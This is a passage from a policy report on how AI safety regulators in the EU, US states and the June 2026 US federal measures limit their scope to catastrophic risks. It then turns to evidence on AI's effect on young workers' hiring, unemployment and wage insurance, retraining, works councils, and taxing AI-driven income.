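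| EU AI Office (model duties) | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, mass manipulation, risks to fundamental rights | Training of at least 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Office | Demands documents, tests models, fines developers, restricts or withdraws models | Privacy in part; jobs and market power not directly |
| California law (from January 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Training above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports within 15 days; fines of up to $1 million | No |
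| New York law (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois law (in stages from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | As in California | As in New York, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | No |

Many models fall below the training thresholds, so they aren't checked even for the dangers on the list. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that only three models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in 2024, he objected that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

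### The American measures of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. White House officials, who had opposed AI regulation until then, began to consider reviewing the most capable models before their release.

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June was milder than that. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom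 the government helps select. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The president probably could not have created a licensing system alone. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that one would need either an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing power under export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. It issued a directive barring anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Claude Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

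On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations. It added that this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*.

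Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that were still unclear in October, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to the British institute, which needs developers' consent to test American models.

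The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both argue that the system is voluntary in name only. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal, and this one had no publicly known version of either. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the withdrawal of Fable arbitrary and suggested that officials were punishing Anthropic for a dispute over military uses of its models. That is a guess about motives, and the models' hacking ability gave officials a real security concern. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

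The government gained a great deal of control over new models that June, but it did not start overseeing any new kinds of harm. The order's test measures only hacking ability, so officials can't use it to assess effects on wages or privacy.

### Anthropic's testing proposal

Anthropic published its own plan for binding rules, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the same month. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

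Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator would see the full report, have access to the developer's most capable models and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. Anthropic recognises that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

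The company wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but it offers several ways to arrange this and does not insist on one. In its main version, an agency could act in four situations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
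4. The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe from one of the four dangers, even with the model's safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, forbid the developer to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests that legislators could limit the agency by requiring it to go to court for each penalty, or by forbidding it to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. The second limit would keep officials from inventing a danger, but also from acting on a real one that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

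The design is deliberately narrow. Anthropic released separate economic proposals at the same time, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the two plans as "two sides of the same challenge". Anthropic sells frontier models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* expected critics to accuse it of trying to lock in its dominance. The thresholds weaken that accusation because they exempt small rivals, although a growing competitor would eventually face costs that Anthropic can already afford.

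### Reasons for a short list

One reason to keep a safety body's task narrow is that different questions about AI require different expertise. A microbiologist may be able to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus, but that skill doesn't help forecast clerks' wages. A small institute that had to cover both subjects would probably do both badly.

Ease of measurement also affects what oversight bodies check. Testers can give a model access to a practice computer network with known flaws and record whether it breaks in, and other testers can repeat the experiment. They can't test a model for job losses this way, because the losses depend on what its buyers do. One bank might use a model to replace half of its clerks, while another uses the same model to serve more customers with its existing staff. In Danielle Allen and her colleagues' terms, capability risks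 such as hacking are much easier to test than interaction risks such as job losses.

A short list also limits arbitrary power. Almost any useful model will take some work away from somebody, so an official who could block models for harming workers could block nearly all of them and choose which companies to spare. For this reason, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, asks for protection against political favouritism in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In June 2026 the government restricted particular companies' models without publishing any rules, which supports his concern.

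But a fixed list may name the wrong dangers. Amodei admits that when Anthropic tries to write a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, unimportant items are likely to take up 95% of the effort while some of the largest risks are left out. He adds that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. This supports keeping rules narrow, but it also means legislators will have to revise them.

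### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear power

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator similar to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Before an American airline can fly a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer has to show the FAA that its design meets published safety standards. The FAA does not assess whether the aircraft will put railway workers out of a job. For forty years a different body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled American airlines' fares and routes. Congress deregulated fares in 1978 and later closed the board, while the FAA went on certifying aircraft. Congress could change economic regulation without reopening the question of safety.

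Others have proposed an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new drug off the American market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA's influence comes mainly from its control over entry to the market, because companies must produce evidence that they would otherwise have little reason to collect. The institute also stresses that the FDA requires proof of a drug's benefits, whereas debates about AI often take the benefits for granted.

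A regulator that applied this idea would require more than existing AI bodies do. It might require the maker of a hiring tool to prove that the tool picks better employees, not just that it lacks dangerous abilities. Proving effectiveness would be harder for general-purpose AI models, which have no single task, than for drugs, which the FDA approves for a stated condition such as high blood pressure.

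Trump's June order rejects this kind of approval, but *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order's classified test could later become the basis for such approval. Even drug approval covers only some of what matters to patients. The FDA does not consider a drug's price, so a medicine can pass every trial and still be too expensive for the people who need it. In Britain, one agency approves medicines and another advises the National Health Service on whether they are worth buying.

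Amodei thinks AI may eventually become more like nuclear material than aircraft, and would then need stricter controls than Anthropic now proposes. Nuclear power also shows how a safety regulator can leave economic questions to others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new ones because the state had justified it on economic grounds. California could therefore refuse a reactor it feared would be a bad investment, even if the commission considered it safe.

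### An invented example: the call centre

Suppose a fictional company called HarbourLine answers telephone calls for banks and shops. It employs 2,000 agents at $40,000 each, or $80 million a year. It buys access to a frontier model that can handle three-quarters of its calls, so it dismisses 1,500 agents and saves $60 million a year in pay. The model costs $15 million a year, which leaves the company $45 million a year better off.

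The new system also analyses the voices of all 3 million callers. It estimates each person's age, mood and state of health, combines these guesses with their past purchases, and predicts the smallest refund they will accept. If 300,000 callers ask for refunds and the system reduces the average payment by $20, HarbourLine's clients keep $6 million that their customers would otherwise have received.

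The model's developer had tested it for Anthropic's four dangers before releasing it. The figures here are as imaginary as the company.

| Danger | Test | Result | Level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Break-ins on 50 practice networks | 4 | 20 |
| Biological weapons | Rise in beginners' scores on a laboratory planning exercise | 2 points | 15 points |
| Loss of control | Attempts to switch off monitoring in 1,000 trials | 0 | 1 |
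| Automated AI research | Week-long research projects completed, out of 40 | 3 | 20 |

HarbourLine's plans do not affect any of the reviews:

1. Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency looks only at hacking ability. Four break-ins out of 50 are too few to make this a covered model.
2. The British and American institutes, if the developer invites them, add tests for biological and chemical weapons. The model passes these too.
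3. Under the state laws, the developer publishes its safety framework and results. The dismissals do not count as a catastrophe, because lost pay is not damage to property. Twenty companies like HarbourLine would together cut $1.2 billion a year in pay, which is more than the $1 billion threshold, but there would still be no weapon, cyberattack, crime or escape. HarbourLine itself has no duties under these laws because it did not train the model.
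4. The EU's AI Office can consider fundamental rights, but it looks for large-scale risks that come from a model's most advanced abilities. One company's refund software would be very unlikely to qualify.
5. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified evaluator agrees with the developer's results. None of the four grounds for action applies, so the agency has no power to block the model.

Stricter tests would not prevent the dismissals. The model would still pass if the developer halved every level of concern, and HarbourLine would dismiss the same 1,500 people if the model had scored zero on every test. Some safety work may even make the dismissals easier, because a model that reliably follows instructions is a better substitute for a clerk.

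HarbourLine might still break other laws, such as those on mass dismissals or personal data. If it operated in the EU, its mood detection would count as emotion recognition, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses would apply from December 2027. Those duties would require it to use the software more carefully but would not restore any of the lost jobs.

### Whether the omission is a fault

Defenders of narrow bodies can reply that preventing catastrophes also protects jobs. American employers cut about 20 million jobs in April 2020, as COVID-19 spread. If a pandemic started with AI's help did similar damage, and testing lowered the annual chance of one by a tenth of a percentage point, testing would prevent an average of 20,000 job losses a year. That is more than 13 times as many as HarbourLine caused. Nobody knows how much testing reduces the risk, but the reduction wouldn't have to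 be large to make a testing institute one of the better ways to protect employment.

This reply justifies such an institute, but the institute would not make up for the pay HarbourLine's former agents lost. They alone would bear that loss, while everyone, including HarbourLine's shareholders, would benefit from a lower risk of pandemics.

Blaming a body for neglecting a task that nobody gave it would also be unfair. The AI Security Institute is no more at fault when an insurer dismisses its clerks than the FAA is when an airline dismisses its cabin crew. The insurer example shows a failure only if labour ministries, courts and legislatures are neglecting the problem too. Some supporters of narrow testing, Anthropic among them, propose separate measures for workers.

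A narrow law can still do harm if it prevents other institutions from acting. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light federal AI law that would override existing and future state laws the administration considers burdensome. If Congress passed a law that dealt only with catastrophic risks but overrode state AI laws on every subject, states might be unable to restrict HarbourLine's analysis of its callers' voices, and no federal rule would replace the state restrictions. Anthropic opposes such a law. It wants federal law to override state laws only if Congress adopts strict rules on catastrophic risk, and then only on the specific functions those rules cover.

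## What happens to people's jobs, and which institutions can help them?

Safety testing does not protect workers from being displaced by a model that works well, so help for them has to come from institutions that deal with employment. The clearest change so far is that American employers are hiring fewer young people into occupations whose tasks AI can do. Most existing programmes, however, help people who have lost a job.

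### How AI changes the demand for workers

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to an economic model by Anton Korinek and colleagues, uses a nurse as its example. AI might chart patients' vital signs without her and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. It might also create new tasks for her, such as checking how well software sorts incoming patients by urgency.

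Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), describe three ways technology affects the demand for labour. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces demand. They also make production cheaper, which can raise sales and create more work in the remaining tasks. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. The balance between these effects determines what happens to employment and wages.

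Suppose a firm's 100 bookkeepers serve ten clients each, and AI software then lets each serve 20. If the firm still has 1,000 clients, it needs only 50 bookkeepers. If lower fees increase the total to 1,500 clients, it needs 75, and with 2,500 clients it needs 125.

More generally, let A be the factor by which each bookkeeper's output rises, and suppose fees fall to 1/A of their old level. Let e be the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which client numbers rise when fees fall by 1%. The number of clients then grows by a factor of Aᵉ. Each bookkeeper serves A times as many of them, so employment changes by a factor of

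Aᵉ / A = Aᵉ⁻¹

Employment grows if the elasticity, e, is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If output per bookkeeper doubles, 100 jobs become 71 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 141 with an elasticity of 1.5. The elasticity can change over time. The economist James Bessen found that American jobs in textiles, steel and cars grew for decades while machines made each worker more productive, then declined as demand approached its limit.

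Pay can move in the opposite direction from employment. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work, so fewer people did the job but their wages rose. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, so more people could do the job and wages fell.

New tasks have created many jobs in the past. Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But the new jobs often went to different people from those who had lost the old ones.

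### Payroll records

The best-known evidence on AI's effect on jobs comes from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) ranked occupations by exposure to AI, a measure of how many of their tasks a language model could greatly speed up. They compared employment in more and less exposed occupations, for workers of different ages, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

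Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extend this work with a fixed sample of 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million people in November 2022. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has since grown by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed.

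Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that by June 2026 the employment gap between young workers in occupations more exposed to AI and those in other occupations had reached 19%. Employment had fallen by about 11% in the first group and grown by about 10% in the second. If each group started with 100 jobs, the first would now have 89, which is 19% below the second's 110. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

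The November 2025 version of the paper reported 16%, but that estimate, unlike the 19% figure, adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. On the newer, simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The adjusted estimates still show a gap in the same direction, but they now depend more on the researchers' choice of statistical model.

Some details suggest that AI is partly responsible. Young people's employment has fallen mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than where they mainly work alongside it. The losses are in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work.

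Other details make it harder to attribute the gap to AI alone. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and part of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present their results as early warning signs, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

### Surveys of unemployment

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They measured exposure to AI partly by what people do with Claude at work, and gave automated tasks twice the weight of tasks in which a person stays involved. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no measured exposure.

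They found no significant difference in how unemployment had changed in the two groups since late 2022, but their method could not detect a difference smaller than about one percentage point. A rise of that size among a quarter of the American labour force would put more than 400,000 extra people out of work, so the result rules out a collapse in office jobs but not a serious loss. The comparison would also miss any harm that affected both groups equally.

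Massenkoff and McCrory did find a possible effect on hiring. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster. Research at the Dallas Fed also points to hiring rather than layoffs, but in its account the main change is that fewer young people move straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from college.

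*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers to see whether employers are turning them away. Their unemployment did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

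Employment can fall in one group of occupations while unemployment among graduates stays stable. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may now sell insurance, and official statistics would count that person as employed. The graduate may still lose a good deal of pay and training.

### Other explanations for weak hiring

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. This is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is to blame. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler (2026) found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring. However, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with those that did not.

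The wider economy also matters. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest share of young people's difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a general fall in job openings. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate that workers with less exposure to AI account for about half of the decline in the rate at which unemployed people find work. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

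Studies of the whole workforce find little change. Researchers at Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable. The Dallas Fed finds that wages in sectors exposed to AI are not falling. Firms that use AI heavily seem to expand faster than similar firms, by 10% to 12% in one analysis of company spending and staffing. But growing firms may spend more on everything, including AI, or they may take business from competitors that then cut jobs.

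The latest official figures are mixed. Carbonaro reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of over 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. With an ageing population and lower immigration, the country needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Employment in insurance had fallen for 13 months in a row. Insurers use AI a good deal, but a national jobs report cannot show whether AI caused the decline.

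Together, the studies give good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is probably one reason. They do not show how much of the decline AI caused. There is no sign yet that established workers are losing their jobs in large numbers.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek and colleagues at Anthropic, models what might happen to the American economy by 2030. Its scenarios vary in how many tasks AI can do, how widely people adopt it, how much it does without help, how much more productive it makes people, and how long displaced workers take to find new jobs.

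In the modest scenario, AI has about the same effect as the internet. In the substantial one, it can do half of all knowledge work, mostly by itself, but people still do most of that work without it. In the extreme one, it outperforms people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and creates almost no new ones for them. The incomes in the table follow from the model's figures for total output (GDP) and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers.

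| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Gain from AI | Labour share | Income of workers | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group receive about $20 trillion in every scenario, so almost all the additional output goes to the owners of capital. The effects also vary widely among workers. In the substantial scenario, knowledge workers' wages are flat while other workers' wages rise, partly because cheaper designs and faster permits lead to more construction. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10% and unemployment rises above the level of a typical recession.

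The model is most useful for showing that a country could become much richer while most of its office workers became poorer. Its results are not forecasts. It leaves out government policy, business cycles and highly capable robots, and because it doesn't follow individual workers, it gives only a rough idea of what displacement costs them. Some of the economists who reviewed it doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

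### Trade Adjustment Assistance and the China shock

One response would be a special programme for people who lose their jobs to AI, similar to the one the United States created for workers who lost theirs because of imports. Congress created that programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, in 1962 to offer retraining, extended income support and help with moving. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators decided whether imports had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs.

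The programme's greatest test was the surge in Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the growth of Chinese imports in each one. American demand also affects imports, so they used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China's own rise as an exporter. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. With Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they later estimated that this competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

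Trade Adjustment Assistance offset very little of this loss. For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, an area's annual wage income fell by about $549 per adult. Government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per person, of which only 23 cents came from Trade Adjustment Assistance and about $8 came from disability benefits. Many people who couldn't find work ended up on disability benefits, which are meant for people unable to work, and few of them ever leave the programme.

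The rules excluded many of those who suffered. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Even after that, a waiter had no claim if his restaurant closed because the local furniture factory had shut, since the restaurant neither competed with imports nor supplied a firm that did.

The people the programme did reach may have gained from it. Benjamin Hyman (2018) used the fact that some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so approval was partly luck. Workers with approved petitions earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. An earlier evaluation by the research firm Mathematica, which matched participants with similar unemployed workers, found that participants earned less even four years later. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because workers who choose long retraining may differ from others in ways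 that matching cannot capture.

Congress let the trade programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in 2022. Several economists now want to adapt the programme. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) describes a plan by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning for Automation Adjustment Assistance. Its funding would start at about $700 million a year, similar to the trade programme's budget, and rise or fall with the number of people AI displaces.

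### Proving that AI cost someone a job

Such a programme would have to decide who lost a job because of AI, which would be harder than tracing job losses to trade. Customs officers record how many chairs enter the country and where they come from, so an investigator can compare imports with a chair factory's falling sales. Nobody keeps a similar record of the work software does inside a company. An accounting firm may already have AI in its word processor, email and tax software before it dismisses anyone.

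Workers can lose their jobs to AI even if their employer doesn't use it. A translation agency might lose customers to a cheaper competitor that relies on AI and then dismiss its translators, perhaps without knowing why the customers left.

Employers' explanations are of limited help in identifying which job losses AI caused. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts in 2025 that American employers attributed to AI. Yet when New York State added a question about automation to the form employers file before mass layoffs, hardly any said it had played a part. A company may want investors to think it is using AI efficiently, but not want to tell a regulator that it has replaced its staff. If benefits depended on the stated cause, workers and employers would both have reason to blame AI for ordinary dismissals.

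Some jobs are lost without anyone being laid off. If a bank used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 30, nobody can identify the 20 people who would have got the other jobs. Since the evidence so far points mainly to reduced hiring, a programme that required proof of displacement would miss most of the people AI has affected.

### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

Workers can collect unemployment insurance without proving that AI caused their job loss. In most American states, it replaces part of a worker's former wage for up to 26 weeks. Using bank records, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel (2019) found that families' spending fell by about 12% in a single month when benefits ran out.

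The usual objection to unemployment benefits is that they discourage people from looking for work. During the Great Recession, Congress extended them to as much as 99 weeks in some states. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues (2019) compared states whose extensions differed in length only because of errors in early unemployment figures. They concluded that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

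American unemployment insurance generally excludes new graduates, because they have no record of earnings. It also excludes most self-employed people. A government could cover both groups without creating a new institution. In Denmark, new graduates can join an unemployment fund and soon claim benefits at a reduced rate, even if they have never had a job.

Wage insurance helps people whose new job pays less than their old one. The trade programme offered a version to workers aged 50 and over, which paid half the difference in wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. A call-centre agent who had earned $40,000 and took a job at $32,000 would have received $4,000 a year.

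Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), compared people who lost their jobs shortly before and after turning 50. Those old enough to qualify for wage insurance were about 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years and earned over $18,000 more in total over four years. The insurance paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

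Wage insurance had weaker results elsewhere, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its *Economic Policy Framework*, which recommends the policy. In a Canadian trial, researchers randomly offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they quickly found full-time work, but the offer did little to get them back to work sooner. The American study covered only people around age 50 who had lost jobs to trade, so its results may not apply to a 30-year-old programmer. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, which would be the main problem if AI reduced demand for workers in many occupations at once.

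### Retraining

How well retraining programmes work depends heavily on their design. A large American trial that ended in 2017 randomly gave some jobseekers access to government-funded training. Access to training did not raise their earnings within 30 months, although counselling and help with finding a job brought modest gains.

Programmes that train people for specific jobs, in partnership with employers, have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2020) reviewed randomised trials of these "sectoral" programmes and found earnings gains of about a tenth to more than a third. But the programmes choose their students carefully. In one, WorkAdvance, only about one applicant in five passed the screening. They also mostly train people on low wages for better jobs, whereas a displaced financial analyst may need to accept a worse one.

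Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) warns that existing evidence on retraining may not apply to rapid change caused by AI. A two-year course is useful only if the job it prepares people for still exists when they finish. If AI advances quickly, it may be safer to pay people while they look for work and let them choose their own training than to rely on officials to predict which occupations will last.

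### Works councils and collective agreements

Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining begin after a job has disappeared or changed, while works councils and trade unions can influence the employer's decision beforehand.

In Germany, employees in any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees. Since 2021, the council has also had the right to call in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. In a company with more than 20 employees, it can negotiate compensation for people affected by major changes. The council usually cannot block job cuts, but it can make the company discuss alternatives first. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a works council, but those that do are mostly large and employ well over a third of private-sector workers.

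Collective agreements can be more specific. After striking for nearly five months in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from requiring writers to use AI, or from reducing their pay by treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers won limits on automated cranes in their 2025 contract. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and film writers and dockworkers have unusual power because their strikes can stop an entire industry.

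There is little evidence yet on how agreements about AI affect the number of jobs. In its research agenda, Anthropic describes existing studies of AI in the workplace as observational and short-term, and offers to fund experiments comparing systems designed with workers to systems imposed by managers.

Germany's experience with industrial robots gives some idea of the likely results. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs there but that growth in services made up for the loss. Existing employees usually stayed with the same firm and took on new tasks, while the harm fell mostly on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing. The study doesn't show that works councils produced this result, but one would expect it from institutions that represent current employees rather than people who have yet to find a job.

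### Is displacement too small to justify new institutions?

The evidence of harm is still modest. People aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of employment in the ADP sample. If about two-thirds of them work in the more exposed occupations, as workers of all ages do, the 19% gap amounts to roughly 1% of the sample's jobs. Many of the people missing from those jobs have probably found others. A review published by Brookings calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. If a government built a large new agency now, the problem it was meant to solve might never arise.

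But waiting also has a downside. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to temporarily displace more than 9% of American workers over a ten-year transition. Congress often takes months to extend benefits after a recession begins, and many families would have used up their savings by then.

Legislators can reduce both risks by deciding in advance when help should expand. A law might add ten weeks of unemployment benefits for every percentage point of unemployment above 5%. At November's rate of 4.0% this would cost nothing, and at 8% it would add 30 weeks. Carbonaro cites forecasts of 4.1% to 4.5% unemployment in 2027, which would not trigger the extra payments. People who expect AI to displace workers and people who doubt it could therefore both accept such a law.

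The United States already has a programme of this kind, called Extended Benefits, but it is poorly designed for lasting displacement. Under the version that some states use, extra weeks of benefits begin when unemployment reaches 6.5% and is at least a tenth higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years. If AI raised a state's unemployment from 4% to 8% and kept it there, the extra payments would stop in the third year because unemployment would no longer be rising, even though just as many people would be out of work. A trigger based only on the level of unemployment would avoid this, but it would commit the government to paying for as long as unemployment stayed high.

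Unemployment may also be the wrong trigger. Anthropic's three-tier economic framework mainly relies on it, but Windfall Trust, a group that follows research on AI and the economy, argues that unemployment would respond late and undercount the people affected, since many would never enter the workforce or would take worse jobs. The group suggests hiring and labour force participation as better measures. Benefits could instead be linked to conditions in a single occupation or industry, which would help young programmers even when the national figures were good. This would require better data than most governments now collect, because surveys include few people in any one occupation and their results vary a lot from month to month.

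Automatic rules also depend on offices that can carry them out. During the pandemic, many American states ran unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems, took months to pay emergency benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Replacing those systems would help anyone who lost a job in the next recession, whether or not AI was a cause.

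## How could the gains from AI be shared, and would the sharing last?

Better unemployment insurance would help people through a gap between jobs. But if AI permanently moved income from workers to the owners of capital, most governments would need another source of revenue, because they depend heavily on taxing wages. They would also have to decide whether to give people cash, shares or a claim on a public fund.

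### Why taxes on wages could fail

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how taxation should change if machines take over most paid work. The percentage of national income that a wage tax raises equals the tax rate times workers' share of that income. A 30% tax raises 18% of national income when workers receive 60% of it, but only 6% when they receive 20%.

Raising the rate helps only up to a point, because people work less as their take-home pay falls. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the largest share of output that a wage tax can raise is

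R = s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output with a labour share of 60%, and about 18% with a labour share of 20%. As the labour share approaches zero, so does the revenue.

Tax revenue from wages can hold steady even as labour's share of output falls. If output tripled while the labour share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would be unchanged, and a 30% tax on them would raise the same amount as before. Revenue from wages would also hold steady in the 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, while the rest of the economy grew. But the government would become smaller relative to the economy while more people needed its help.

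### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does most of the work, but people still own the capital and spend most of the income. Governments would then rely mainly on consumption taxes, such as the value-added tax (VAT) that European countries already charge.

A consumption tax falls on wages, profits and old savings when people spend them. With a 25% tax, someone who has $100,000 can buy goods worth $80,000 and pays $20,000 to the government, as if the government had taken 20% of the money at the start. A consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on wages and existing wealth.

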